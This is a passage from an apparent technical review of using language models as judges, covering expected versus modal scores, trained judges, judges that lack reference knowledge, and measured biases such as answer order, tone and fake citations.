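Averaged over the four judges, explanations lowered RewardBench accuracy by 6.5 points with the expected score but by only 1.4 points with the modal score. This suggests that most of the drop with the expected score comes from losing the information in the spread of the rating probabilities, and a smaller part from explanations that lead to worse ratings. For GPT-4o, the differences are too small to matter.

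But explanations helped the small models a lot when they picked the better of two answers instead of rating them. Prometheus 2 reached 75.4% on MT-Bench with an explanation and 33.4% without one, which is worse than guessing. Comparing two answers seems to be too hard for these models unless they can work through it in writing.

Lai and colleagues found a similar pattern with other models and three datasets of human ratings. Having the model reason before scoring improved the modal score, but it improved the expected score for only about half of the models. For GPT-4o mini, reasoning raised the modal score's average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.514 to 0.526 and lowered the expected score's from 0.551 to 0.544, so the expected score still agreed better with people.

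These experiments show that a narrow distribution after one explanation is poor evidence that the judge would give the same rating again. For a judge that always reasons, several complete runs are a better guide. The experiments used brief explanations and models from 2025 or earlier, and Wang, Zhang and Choi tried only one prompt for each form of judging. The results therefore don't show that long reasoning hurts a leading model of 2026, which may use it to catch errors that a quick rating would miss.

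### Training judges to reason and average

Developers can also train a judge to give an accurate expected score after it has reasoned. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct rating token. This loss doesn't depend on how far the other ratings are from the correct one. Suppose a text deserves a 1, and two judges each give "1" a probability of 0.6. One gives the remaining 0.4 to "2", and the other gives it to "5". Both have a loss of 0.51, but their expected scores are 1.4 and 2.6.

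TRACT adds the squared error of the expected score, which is 0.16 for the first judge and 2.56 for the second. If $\hat{y}$ is the expected score after reasoning $c$ and $y^*$ is the correct rating, the loss is

$$(\hat{y} - y^*)^2 - \log p(c, y^* \mid x)$$

Both terms are needed because, with squared error alone, a judge evenly split between 1 and 5 would have no loss on a text that deserves a 3. The second term penalises that split and also trains the judge to write the reasoning.

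Chiang and colleagues trained the judge in two stages because they started with explanations written by GPT-4, while the finished judge has to generate its own. After the first stage, the judge's typical error on the training texts was 0.12 points when it was given GPT-4's explanations and 0.63 when it used its own. In the second stage, they paired the first judge's explanations with the correct ratings and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. The new judge's error was 0.45 points, both with the explanations it was trained on and with those it generated itself.

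With Mistral 7B, the average Pearson correlation with the reference ratings on four datasets was 0.557 for ordinary training with explanations and printed ratings, 0.623 for training on the expected score without explanations, and 0.650 for TRACT. Without its second stage, TRACT reached only 0.556. So explanations can help an expected score, but the gain was fairly small and depended on training the judge with explanations like those it writes itself.

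REAL instead uses reinforcement learning, in which the model generates different outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The judge writes several explanations for each text, and an explanation gets a higher reward if the expected score after it is closer to the correct rating. Suppose the correct rating is 5 and two explanations both lead to a printed 5, but with expected scores of 4.99 and 4.70. REAL gives the first a higher reward, whereas a reward based only on the printed number would be the same for both.

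In Zhang and colleagues' own runs with Mistral 7B, the average correlation was 0.632 for TRACT, 0.641 after further reinforcement learning with the plain accuracy reward, and 0.679 for REAL. For Qwen3 32B, it was 0.527 before training, 0.626 after training on the expected score, and 0.710 with REAL. The gains over TRACT came from the three datasets that were less like the training data. On one of these, FLASK, however, the untrained Qwen3 32B had a higher rank correlation than the version trained with REAL (0.604 against 0.586).

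Averaging over ten explanations instead of one raised REAL's correlation only from 0.679 to 0.681, and TRACT's results were also stable as the number grew, so neither method needs repeated runs. But GPT-4 produced the training ratings and some of the test ratings, so part of the improvement comes from imitating GPT-4 more closely rather than from agreeing more with people.

### Ratings from inside the model

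A language model processes text through a stack of layers. It converts the last layer's output into a raw score for each token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. LAGER, the method in *Beyond the Surface*, also converts the inner layers' outputs into logits, which gives a set of rating logits for every layer. It takes a weighted sum of these sets, converts the result into probabilities and computes the expected score. Lai and colleagues leave the model unchanged and learn only the sum's weights, one per layer. They do this once per model, using a small set of human-rated texts.

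They tried this because inner layers often agreed with people better than the last one did. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, agreement was highest at around layers 20 to 30 and dropped at the top. They suggest that the last layer specialises in predicting the next token and loses some of the finer assessment on the way. These are the average rank correlations with human ratings on three datasets, with and without reasoning:

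| Model | Modal score | Expected score | LAGER, equal weights | LAGER, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | 0.417 | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.501 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.474 | 0.499 | 0.509 | 0.531 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.498 | 0.530 | 0.537 | 0.540 |

The learned weights help, but for these models, switching from the modal to the expected score usually helps at least as much and needs no human ratings. With equal weights, LAGER was worse than the ordinary expected score for InternLM3. Although the expected score generally does better than the modal score, its correlation was 0.024 lower for Llama 3.3 70B. LAGER with learned weights still did better than both for that model.

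*RELISH* (Su and Lease, 2026) drops rating tokens altogether and trains a small network to predict the score from a frozen model's internal representations. On six datasets covering sentence similarity, translation quality and code quality, its average Pearson correlation was about 10% higher than that of the next best method, which trains the whole model on the expected score. The approach avoids the problems with rating tokens, but it needs labelled examples for each task and returns a single number, not a distribution. Like LAGER, it needs access to the model's internals, which rules out models available only through a commercial service.

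### Typed decision models

A newer kind of model, the typed decision model, makes the extraction steps unnecessary. It takes a text and a question with a fixed set of options, and returns a probability for each option in a single pass without generating text. The best-known one is Jev, from TypeSafe. By early October 2026, at least eight were available through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

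Most of them are converted language models. Perplexity Decider, for example, is the language model Qwen3.8-27B with its text output replaced by a component that scores options. The request lists the options, so there are no stray tokens to discard, and "10" is as easy to offer as "9". These models also write no reasoning that would narrow the distribution. The expected score follows directly from the returned probabilities. Jev rounds these to two decimals, which can shift a score on a 1-to-5 scale by a few hundredths of a point.

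Lukassen and colleagues tested the eight models on choosing the better of two answers. On 439 questions ranging from code to role play, the eight models agreed with the dataset's preferred answer 65% to 78% of the time, compared with 72% to 80% for the five language models from 2026. Perplexity Decider reached 75% and the language model it is built on reached 72%, so the conversion doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy on this task. Six of the eight gave the same verdict more than 99.7% of the time when given the same question again. Putting the same text into separate fields changed 0.8% of Jev's verdicts and 10.4% of Solar Decide's.

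The typical 2026 language model cost 37 times as much per judgment and took six times as long. Most of that difference comes from the explanation of 90 to 540 tokens that the prompt required. The price gap would be much smaller for a language model that printed only a rating.

How these models choose between two answers is weak evidence of how they use a rating scale. *More Choices, Fewer Decisions* (September 2026) reports that they tend to use only part of an ordered scale, a problem it calls ordinal-scale bias. The part they use depends on the model and the task, so the bias isn't simply a preference for low or middle scores.

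For example, a model grading essays might put nearly all of its probability on 2 and 3, so its expected scores would fall between 2 and 3. They could still rank the essays well, but a pass mark of 4 would fail every student, and a 2.8 from this model couldn't be compared with a 2.8 from another. Offering more levels wouldn't necessarily help, because the model may not use them. Anyone planning to use a model for ratings should first run it on texts that people have rated across the whole scale, to see which ratings it gives.

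## When the judge does not know the answer

A judge may give a 4 to the reply recommending bleach for a kettle because it does not know that bleach is the wrong thing to use, or because the reply's confident tone raises the rating even though the judge does know. Order, length and authorship can also sway a judge that knows the answer, but a lack of knowledge is a separate problem and needs different remedies.

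### What the text alone can show

A judge can rate fluency, tone and structure from the text alone, but other qualities depend on something outside it. The judge needs the original article to tell whether a summary is faithful, and some knowledge of chemistry to tell whether advice about kettles is safe. It has to be able to do a calculation itself to tell whether the result is right.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe an error that nobody could find from the reply alone. A user asked what it usually costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain enough information, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs, because the reply looks like sensible caution. When the same judge also saw the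 passages, it flagged the reply.

Kumar and colleagues measured the balanced accuracy of three judges on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims with their sources. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items that a judge flags and the share of sound items that it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the sources and 0.775 to 0.795 with them. Their prices differed at least tenfold, but using a more expensive judge made very little difference compared with showing the judge the source.

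### GPT-4 and ten mathematics questions

The best-known early evidence is a small test in which Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge answers to ten mathematics questions from MT-Bench. The answers came from two much weaker models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, and GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 cases, it accepted an incorrect answer as correct. The number fell to 6 when GPT-4 reasoned before judging, and to 3 when it had a reference answer. With so few questions, the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance, but the drop from 14 is large.

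GPT-4 solved one elementary problem correctly when asked separately, but misjudged the candidates after reading their wrong solutions. The references were also GPT-4's own answers, so they contained nothing it couldn't work out for itself. The test therefore shows mainly that a judge can misjudge answers to problems it is able to solve.

### Grading questions that the judge got wrong

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the judge can't answer the question. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each. One question asks how a two-year lease of telephones starting on 1 April 2023 affects the accounts for 2023. The lease requires one payment of $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each lease year. The payments average $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875.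 An answer that reported the $3,000 paid in 2023 would be wrong, but it could read just as well.

Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and had six models answer all the questions. Three people marked each of the 1,200 answers right or wrong, and the researchers dropped the 14% without a clear consensus. Five of the six models then served as judges. Because people had marked the judges' own answers, the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it hadn't.

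The table shows the judges' agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) when the judges picked the correct answer from a pair with one right and one wrong. A verdict that changed with the order of the answers counted as a tie. "Own" means that the judge wrote the reference.

| Judge | Judge was right: no reference | Own | Human | Judge was wrong: no reference | Own | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
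| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on the others. A human solution raised the second figure to 0.83, so most of the problem was that GPT-4o didn't have the right answer, rather than that those questions were harder to grade. GPT-4o got only 68% of the finance questions right, so this affected a large part of the benchmark.

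Judges that don't know the answer also tend to be too generous. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found in tests in three languages that judges without a reference often gave credit for wrong answers. Adding the reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with human judgments on the subset that people had marked. This bias tends to inflate a model's score, and asking more questions won't average it out.

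### When the judge writes its own reference

Having the judge write its own reference helps if the judge can answer the question correctly. In the table, this raised kappa for all five judges on the questions they had got right, but on the questions they had got wrong, it lowered kappa for four judges and made no difference for Phi 4. In the kettle example, a reference recommending vinegar for limescale would make the bleach reply easy to catch, but a judge that wrongly recommended bleach in its reference might then mark down a reply that correctly suggests vinegar.

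Writing its own references raised GPT-4o's kappa by 0.08 on questions it could answer and lowered it by 0.14 on the rest. If kappas could simply be averaged, the gain and loss would cancel out when the judge could answer about 64% of the questions. GPT-4o could answer only slightly more than that share of the finance questions, so its own references would have helped little overall. When judges marked single answers as correct or incorrect, their own references made no consistent difference.

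Checking a machine-written reference seems to be nearly as good as writing one by hand. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges had an overall kappa of 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers and 0.69 with human-written ones. The margins of error of the last two overlap. With references that people had edited to be wrong, kappa fell to 0.21. Skipping the check is risky, since Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 references GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

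Judges don't always defer to a reference, either. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and tested whether judges still graded by them. A broad range of judges became much less reliable because they often went by their own beliefs instead. Telling GPT-4o more directly to follow the reference helped somewhat, but having it reason first usually made things worse. Overruling a wrong reference can lead to a fairer grade, but a judge might also overrule a correct one when its own belief is false. The human columns in the table suggest that this was fairly uncommon for GPT-4o, perhaps because those references set out their reasoning, which may be more convincing than a name alone.

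### References for open-ended work

Unlike finance questions, most of the work that people give to judges has no single right answer. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested whether reference answers help judges on five sets of human-labelled pairs that cover following instructions, conversation and summarization. GPT-4o wrote the references and eleven weaker models judged. Their average accuracy rose from 72.3% with a standard prompt and no reference to 79.1% with a reference and a prompt that explained how to use it.

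Explaining how to use the reference seems to matter as much as the reference itself. The researchers' prompt without a reference reached 73.7%. An older prompt that supplied GPT-4o's answer with little guidance reached 74.0%, hardly more than the 73.3% for the same prompt when each judge wrote its own reference. The successful prompt included instructions to check facts against the reference and to discourage content that went beyond it. The second instruction could penalize an answer for strengths the reference lacks, although it evidently helped more than it hurt on these datasets.

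References also raised the average agreement between two judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. One would expect about this much of a rise from the gain in accuracy, so it isn't separate evidence that references work. If two judges were each right 72.3% of the time and made independent errors, they would agree on $0.723^2 + 0.277^2$, or about 60% of pairs. At 79.1% accuracy they would agree on about 67%. Real judges agree much more often than this, with or without references, because they tend to get the same pairs wrong.

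The weaker judges gained the most. Llama 3 8B went from 60.1% to 77.5%, while Llama 3.1 70B, already the best of the eleven, went from 85.2% to 85.9%. References may still help strong judges, since GPT-4o's answers may have contained little information that the 70B model lacked. In a smaller test on deliberately misleading pairs, human-edited references improved every frontier judge that Shi and colleagues tried.

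A reference can also make a judge less accurate. When Kumar and colleagues asked for errors in news summaries, a larger share of the judge's complaints pointed to real errors if it was shown the article. Adding a correct reference summary alongside the article erased 82% of that gain, presumably because the judge treated harmless differences from the reference as mistakes. Shi and colleagues did see a gain from references on their summarization set, where the result rose from 70.2% to 74.5%. But their judges were choosing the better of two summaries, and resemblance to a good summary is more useful evidence for that than for finding errors, where the judge needs the article.

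### Students' mathematics

A correct reference doesn't guarantee correct grading. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, gave four judges 224 real exam solutions by high-school students, together with a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme for each problem. The researchers also had language models write 224 solutions to the same problems in the role of a student, and the same experts marked both sets. The figures are percentages of solutions:

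| Judge | Exact score, students | Exact score, AI-written | Off by 2+ points, students | Off by 2+ points, AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9 | 57.8 | 26.3 | 17.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7 | 67.6 | 28.7 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9 | 51.6 | 41.1 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9 | 37.4 | 48.7 | 43.4 |

A two-point error usually means that the judge gave credit for a substantial step missing from the solution, or overlooked one the student had included. A second human marker graded 50 of the students' solutions, matched the first marker's score exactly on 82% of them, and never differed by two points. The marking scheme was therefore clear enough for people to apply.

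The judges had the answer, so not knowing it can't explain this. Of Gemini's 64 large disagreements with the experts, 26 were about how severely to treat an error, often because Gemini gave partial credit that the scheme didn't allow. Another 20 mostly involved logical gaps that it let pass, and 18 involved skipped steps or unusual presentation. Mao and colleagues suggest that students make more varied mistakes than language models do, and that students' reasoning is harder for judges to predict. This is plausible, but the AI-written solutions may also have been more clearly right or wrong, which would make them easier to mark. Either way, a judge tested only on machine-written answers may do much worse on human ones.

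### Consistent but wrong

None of these errors need show up when the judge grades the same text again. Suppose that a judge's ratings of a text are on average $b$ points away from the right one and have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If we average $n$ independent runs, the expected squared error is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Averaging repeated judgments reduces only the second term, the variance. If the bleach reply deserves a 1 and the judge's ratings average 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the expected squared error is 9.25 for one run and 9.01 for the average of twenty.

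In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) measured both properties in September. A small version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored every answer from 0 to 100, and two small judge models, run on a local computer, scored each one three times with the same rubric.

| Judge | Same score in all three runs | Pearson correlation with people | Average excess over people's scores |
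|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23.0 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 9.5 points |

The more consistent judge agreed less well with people. The human raters agreed closely with each other (the average correlation between two of them was 0.967), so disagreement among them doesn't explain the judges' low correlations. The judges' lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain them either, because both judges correlated with people's scores much better on factual questions (0.59 and 0.68) than on writing (0.16 and 0.13), where most of what a judge needs is in the text. The judges are small and old, so these correlations are not typical of judges in 2026, but the distinction between consistency and accuracy applies to any judge. Norman and colleagues found two judges in commercial use that repeated their verdicts reliably but were strongly affected by the order of the answers.

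Agreement between different judges is only slightly better evidence than repeating the same judge, because different judges can make the same mistakes, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of them share. Tiwari's two judges correlated more with each other (0.53) than either did with people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 mistakes that a version of Jev, the typed decision model, made on HealthBench. Three language models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent of Jev's.

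A better check is to have the judge grade some answers whose quality is known. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, gives its judges the reference solution for each case and has them grade three control answers: the reference solution itself, the solution to a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts. A judge that rates the last one highly is clearly wrong, however consistent it is. Grading the controls correctly is weaker evidence that a judge is accurate, because most real answers fall between these extremes and are harder to grade.

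### Will stronger judges solve the problem?

The judges in *No Free Labels* date from 2024. A stronger model can answer more of the questions, so it grades fewer of them without knowing the answer. The large gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench, mentioned earlier, is probably an example of this.

People often want a judge to compare the newest models on questions hard enough to separate them. If leading models fail 40% of a benchmark, a judge of similar ability won't know the answer to about 40% of the questions, however capable both are. A candidate that outperforms the judge may lose points for a correct answer when the judge believes a wrong one. Progress in judge models helps most when the judge is well ahead of the models it grades, or when the questions stay the same.

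A model's general ability is also an imperfect guide to how well it judges. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, 14 models checked feedback on 366 faulty computer programs. Most accepted nearly all the feedback, right or wrong, and a high general ranking didn't predict good checking. In *RealMath-Eval*, GPT-5.2 made large errors in grading students' solutions considerably more often than Gemini 3 Pro, although high-school mathematics is easy for leading models. In *Judging Against the Reference*, even strong judges often failed to grade by the reference answer when it was wrong, and the problem persisted across model sizes.

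A stronger judge also can't recover information it never received, such as the missing sources on LLM-AggreFact. A search tool might supply a missing public fact, but not a missing patient record or company policy.

Checking whether the judge's ignorance is a problem for a particular task takes fairly little work. An evaluator can have the judge answer a sample of the questions, have an expert mark those answers, and then compare the judge's grading with and without verified references. If the references change many verdicts, the judge needs either the references or expert-written criteria that contain the same knowledge.

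## What counts as a bias, and the effect of order

A bias is a systematic change in a judge's verdict caused by something that should not matter, such as which of two answers comes first. Even a judge that can identify the right answer can be biased in this way. The definition excludes unsystematic changes, which are noise, and changes caused by something that should matter, which are justified preferences.

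Suppose a judge compares two replies about cleaning a kettle, one recommending bleach and the other vinegar. If it gives different verdicts on the same prompt, that is noise. If it prefers the vinegar reply more often after someone adds a useful warning about hot steam to that reply, the change is justified. If it tends to pick whichever reply comes first, it has a bias, which averaging repeated runs won't remove.

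Asking a judge the same question twice is enough to detect noise, but telling a bias from a justified preference requires an outside standard. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted answer. This preference could be justified, since formatting can make a text easier to read. Soumik therefore had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. The sample is small, but the gap is too large for readability to explain much of it. The fifth judge, GPT-4o, chose the formatted answer 53% of the time.

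Order is a simpler case because nobody could defend a preference for whichever answer comes first.

### Changing one thing and subtracting chance

Researchers usually test a judge for bias by taking a case it has decided, changing one detail that should make no difference, and checking whether the verdict changes. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) define the robustness rate as the share of verdicts that stay the same after such a change. They also resend some prompts unchanged and define the consistency rate as the share of those verdicts that stay the same.

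A low robustness rate can come from bias or from noise. To separate the two, Lukassen and colleagues subtract one rate from the other and call the result the excess:

$$\text{excess} = \text{consistency rate} - \text{robustness rate}$$

If 96% of verdicts stay the same when the judge is asked again, and 90% stay the same when the two answers are swapped, the excess change from swapping is 6 percentage points. Verdicts changed in 10% of cases after the swap, but about 4% would have changed anyway.

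The excess slightly understates the bias of an inconsistent judge. Suppose chance changes 10 of a judge's 100 verdicts, and a misleading cue changes 20. If the two act independently, chance changes about 2 of those 20 back, leaving 18, and changes about 8 of the other 80. That makes 26 changed verdicts, compared with 10 on a plain repeat, so the excess is 16 instead of 20. In general, if the cue changes a share $q$ of the verdicts and chance changes a share $r$, the excess is $q(1-2r)$. Apart from sampling error, the excess can't be more than $q$ if chance changes verdicts as often with the cue as without it.

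Even a tiny excess can be statistically significant if the judge almost always gives the same answer on a repeat run. Lukassen and colleagues therefore count a result as a bias only when the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 5 points. Among the typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing text, 81 of 88 results were statistically significant, but only 43 met the stricter rule.

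The excess also doesn't show which position a judge favours overall. A judge that favours the first answer on coding questions and the second on role play could have a large excess for order but no overall preference for either position. Finding the overall preference requires counting how often each position wins.

### The CALM catalogue

Ye and colleagues' test collection, CALM, covers twelve possible biases. Nine of them involve a change to the answers or to the prompt around them:

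- swapping the order of the answers
- padding an answer with redundant text
- replacing "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with the names of well-known models
- claiming that most people prefer one answer
- adding an irrelevant remark, for example that one assistant loves pasta
- breaking an answer's reasoning while keeping its conclusion
- adding a fake citation
- rewriting an answer in an emotional tone
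- giving one assistant an identity, such as refugee

In the other three tests, the judge reasons step by step before giving its verdict, scores its own answers, or scores a revised answer along with its earlier version. Reasoning first is supposed to change some verdicts, so that test measures a benefit more than a bias.

The six judges in the 2024 study had robustness rates for order ranging from 57% for ChatGPT to 83% for Claude 3.5. Ye and colleagues didn't calculate the excess, but it follows from their figures. GPT-4-Turbo was almost as robust as Claude 3.5, at 82%, but it repeated only 86% of its verdicts on unchanged prompts, while Claude repeated 92%. The excess was therefore about 4 points for GPT-4-Turbo, 8 for Claude, 15 for GPT-4o and 34 for ChatGPT. When the judges had to choose among three or four answers, most of them kept their verdict less than half the time. Part of that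 drop is expected, because a verdict can change in more ways when there are more answers.

CALM has two weaknesses that can make a judge look better than it is. Its released data always shows the better answer first, so a judge that favours the first position looks accurate. CALM also puts most cues, such as citations, on the worse answer. If only the worse answers had citations, a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would look perfectly robust.

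### The rerun of October 2026

Lukassen and colleagues corrected both problems when they ran CALM's tests on seven language models and eight typed decision models. They showed the better answer first in half of the cases and added tests with citations and padding on the better answer. A third new test included a note that one assistant was a software engineer, to measure how much adding any note changes verdicts. Each judge faced 13,251 altered prompts across twelve tests, which were these three and the nine CALM tests that apply to typed decision models.

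Most tests used 439 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The tests for tone, padding and broken reasoning used questions with a definite answer, mostly from mathematics and science. GPT-4-Turbo had written two correct answers to each of these, one less clear and coherent than the other.

The table gives the excess in points. The last two columns show the lowest and highest values among the five language models of 2026 and the eight typed decision models.

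| What changed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Language models of 2026 | Typed decision models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone, on either answer | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 | 24 to 39 |
| Fake citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 | 8 to 38 |
| Fake citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 | 8 to 18 |
| Order of the answers | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 | 8 to 24 |
| Claimed majority for the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 27 |
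| Famous model's name on the worse answer | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 | 2 to 21 |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 | 2 to 14 |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 10 |
| Broken reasoning in the better answer | 35 | 1 | 2 to 10 | 1 to 12 |
| Irrelevant remark | 4 | 5 | 1 to 7 | 1 to 6 |
| Identity of one assistant | 4 | 3 | 0 to 2 | 2 to 9 |
| "Software engineer" note | 4 | 4 | −1 to 2 | 2 to 5 |

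Breaking the reasoning in the better answer makes that answer worse, so the judge should change its verdict. This test measures the share of verdicts that wrongly stayed the same, again corrected for chance.

Each of the eight typed decision models had a bias in at least three of the twelve tests, and one had a bias in eight tests. All of the models reacted to order and tone. Five followed a claimed majority, which none of the 2026 language models did by the 5-point rule. This weakness can appear when developers convert a language model into a typed decision model. Qwen3.8-27B had an excess of 6 for claimed majorities, while Perplexity Decider and Clef, both built on it, had 26 and 27.

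Naming an identity changed about as many verdicts as calling the assistant a software engineer, so the 9-point change in the most affected model is not by itself evidence of prejudice. Lukassen and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that the judges are fair, because identity in real texts appears through names, dialect or topic, not in an explicit note.

Typed decision models rarely change a verdict by chance, so comparing them with language models on the robustness rate alone is misleading. The median typed decision model looks more robust than the median 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests by that rate, but in only three by the excess.

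The 2026 language models were not clearly less biased overall than GPT-4o. The median excess, averaged over the twelve tests, was 9.7 for the 2026 models, 8.7 for GPT-4o, 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11.5 for the typed decision models. The newer judges react much less to order but more to citations and to padding on the better answer. The average depends on which tests are included, and tone and citations contribute a lot to it, although it is unclear how much of the reaction to either is bias.

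### Are the reactions to tone and citations biases?

The tone test used answers that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When the better answer was replaced with its emotional version, the median typed decision model chose it 42% of the time, down from 99% for the original, and the median 2026 language model chose it 30% of the time, down from 97%. Rewriting the worse answer had almost no effect, since the judges were already rejecting it. A cheerful tone did the least harm. The median 2026 language model kept its verdict on 56% of pairs when the better answer was cheerful, but on only 20% to 25% when it was sad, angry or fearful.

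Both answers in each pair were correct, so these falls don't mean that the judges picked wrong answers. The better answer was better only in qualities such as clarity, which an emotional rewrite can easily spoil. One angry version of a solution asks the user, "Do I have to spell it out for you?" Many people would prefer a rambling but friendly solution. Lukassen and colleagues accept that the rewrites may have changed more than the tone, and say that only rewrites with equal clarity could show how much of the fall is due to bias. Some rewrites changed nearly every model's verdict and others changed almost none, which would make sense if some of them really were worse answers.

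For citations, GPT-4-Turbo invented a book, a web address or a quotation to support an answer. Judges punished the answer that contained it:

| Share of verdicts for the better answer | No citation | Citation on the worse answer | Citation on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median typed decision model | 66% | 81% | 41% |
| Median language model of 2026 | 67% | 89% | 31% |

These judges' verdicts mostly follow the citation, so the rise to 81% and 89% doesn't make them better judges. CALM's 2024 judges tended to trust citations, but in the rerun only GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

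Some of these citations may deserve distrust. One quotes Nelson Mandela as explaining in a 1994 interview that the last step in a young bird's development is to leave the nest. An answer that invents a quotation like this should lose some credit. A test with real, relevant sources could show whether judges lower an answer's score just because it contains a citation.

The study is also limited to pairwise tests, so it doesn't cover judges that rate one answer at a time. In each pair, one answer is labeled as better, but some of the rejected answers may be as good as the preferred ones. This affects the accuracy figures but not the excess, which compares a judge only with itself.

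### Order from 2023 to 2026

The best-known early test of the effect of order is part of MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions twice, then asked three judges to compare each pair of answers in both orders. In a few cases, a judge replied in the wrong format.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
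|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

The test was deliberately hard, because both answers came from the same model and were nearly equal, sometimes so close that people couldn't tell which was better. A judge that chose at random would give the same verdict in both orders only half the time, so GPT-4's 65% consistency doesn't by itself show a bias. But a random judge would favour the first and second answers equally often, and GPT-4 favoured the first six times as often as the second.

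Some of the apparent effect of position came from the assistants' labels. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2%, and it favoured the second answer more often than the first. Its earlier preference had apparently been more for the label "Assistant A" than for the first position.

In the 2026 rerun, where the answers differed more, the excess for order was 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 21 for GPT-4o and at most 6 for the newer language models. The improvement is large, but the confidence intervals for Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Haiku 5.5 reach 10 and 9 points, so those two may still have a modest bias. The typed decision models ranged from 8 points for Jev and Perplexity Decider to 24 for Tev1. Five favoured the second answer and three the first. Every judge's prompt included an instruction to ignore the order, which evidently isn't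 enough to prevent the bias.

We can't tell from these results why typed decision models are so sensitive to order. The cause could be their training, the format of the request or the lack of a written explanation. Noise also explains part of the difference between Clef and a language model. Swapping the answers changed 13.9% of Clef's verdicts and 14.8% of those of Qwen3.8-27B, the model it is built on. Qwen has the lower excess only because it changes about 9% of its verdicts when the same request is repeated, whereas Clef changes none.

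Other recent experiments show that order can still strongly affect language models' judgments. In *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's comparisons of SummEval summaries in 908 cases, compared with 142 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Haiku picked the same position both times in 795 of its 908 cases, and in 794 of these it picked the second. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in chatbot replies, tested eight judges under two conditions. Only GPT-5.4 showed no clear preference for a position in either condition. Most of the others favoured the second version, while Llama 4 Maverick favoured the first.

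In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video editing, three runs of Gemini 3 Pro with the videos in the same order agreed with each other 83% to 87% of the time. But how often AI edits beat human ones depended heavily on which video came first.

Soumik concludes, more optimistically, that the effect of order is now negligible. When the five judges compared two identical answers, the rates at which they chose the first and the second differed by at most 4 percentage points. But identical answers are a very easy test for a judge that may declare a tie, so a useful test needs answers that are different but close in quality. The judges that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2023 always called identical answers a tie, even Claude-v1, which gave the same verdict in both orders on less than a quarter of the nearly equal pairs.

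### Remedies for order in pairwise judging

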